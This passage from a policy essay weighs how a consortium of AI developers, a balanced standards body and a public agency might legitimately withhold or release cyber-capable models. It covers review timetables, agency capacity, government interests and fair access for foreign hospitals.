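Now suppose the six companies vote five to one to sell the same models to anybody, and promise not to check customers more strictly than the shared rules require. The dissenter wanted stricter checks and has to give them up. Without that promise, each company would be releasing its own model, and any case for public control would rest only on the danger of the models.

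The same people have a vote as before, but the objectors' interests change. The small developer is probably content, because it can sell its model too. The Kenyan hospitals and their attackers can both buy the models. Scott Dresen, security chief at the American hospital group Corewell Health, told Becker's Hospital Review that such models shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. A hospital that can't update its systems quickly may lose more from faster attacks than it gains from using the models to find flaws in its own software.

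The timetable has to change most, because the review must now come before the decision takes effect. The members would have to give their reasons by day 7, take comments until day 52, vote by day 80 and let the agency decide by day 90. Only then could the companies sell the models to everyone. The hospitals would wait at most 90 days after a decision to withhold, unless the members renew the hold, while everyone would wait at least 90 days after a decision to release. The companies could reduce the loss from this delay by supplying customers who pass identity checks in the meantime.

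The answer for day 60 also changes. If the models are already on sale and the danger proves *understated*, the companies can cut off customers who use the models through their servers, but that won't undo any theft of patient records that has already happened. If the companies have published the weights, neither an expiry date nor an agency's power to send the decision back will help.

### What better procedure can and cannot repair

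Better procedures can fix many of the problems with the closed group's decision. The hospitals can get the criteria and reasons for it, the small developer can have someone other than a competitor judge its score, and a mistaken hold can end after 70 or 90 days instead of 180.

It can't settle whether the limit should be 50 or 80, because that depends on how much danger people will accept. It also can't stop an outside developer from releasing a comparable model on day 30. If that happens, the members should end the hold.

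The balanced body also cannot give itself authority over people who never appointed it. An agency can supply that authority in its own country if a law gives it the task, but it must also be able to do the job. The US centre that tests AI models has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. An agency in that condition might approve the hold without being able to tell whether the test was sound.

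A government may also have its own reasons to restrict access. When about 50 organisations were using Mythos, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials feared, among other things, that more users would limit the government's use of the model. If the agency supervising the eighteen belonged to a government that used the same models, the agency should have to disclose that interest, as the developers disclose theirs.

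Foreign applicants are especially exposed to government restrictions. Anthropic had invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Glasswing. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA learned it could no longer take part after a US order restricted foreign access to some of Anthropic's models. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reports that someone challenged the government in court. The Kenyan hospitals might also be able to sue over an agency's order, but they could not vote for the officials who issued it.

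On these facts, each of the five developers is entitled to decide for itself to withhold its own models for 180 days, but they aren't entitled to hold the dissenter to its promise for that long or to impose their limit on the small developer. A joint hold of a few days while officials examine the evidence would be much easier to excuse.

The balanced body has a good claim to write the test, and could justify a 90-day hold if the danger were urgent and no public agency could yet act. It should not renew the hold on its own authority. The same hold would be legitimate in a country whose public agency oversaw it and could repeat the test and hear from customers who were refused access. A renewal under that agency would also be legitimate if the evidence still supported it.

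The Kenyan hospitals have a weaker reason to accept even the agency's decision. The eighteen should let them apply on the same terms as American hospitals. If they can't meet the security requirements, the developers should search the hospitals' software for flaws free of charge, beginning in the first week of the hold.
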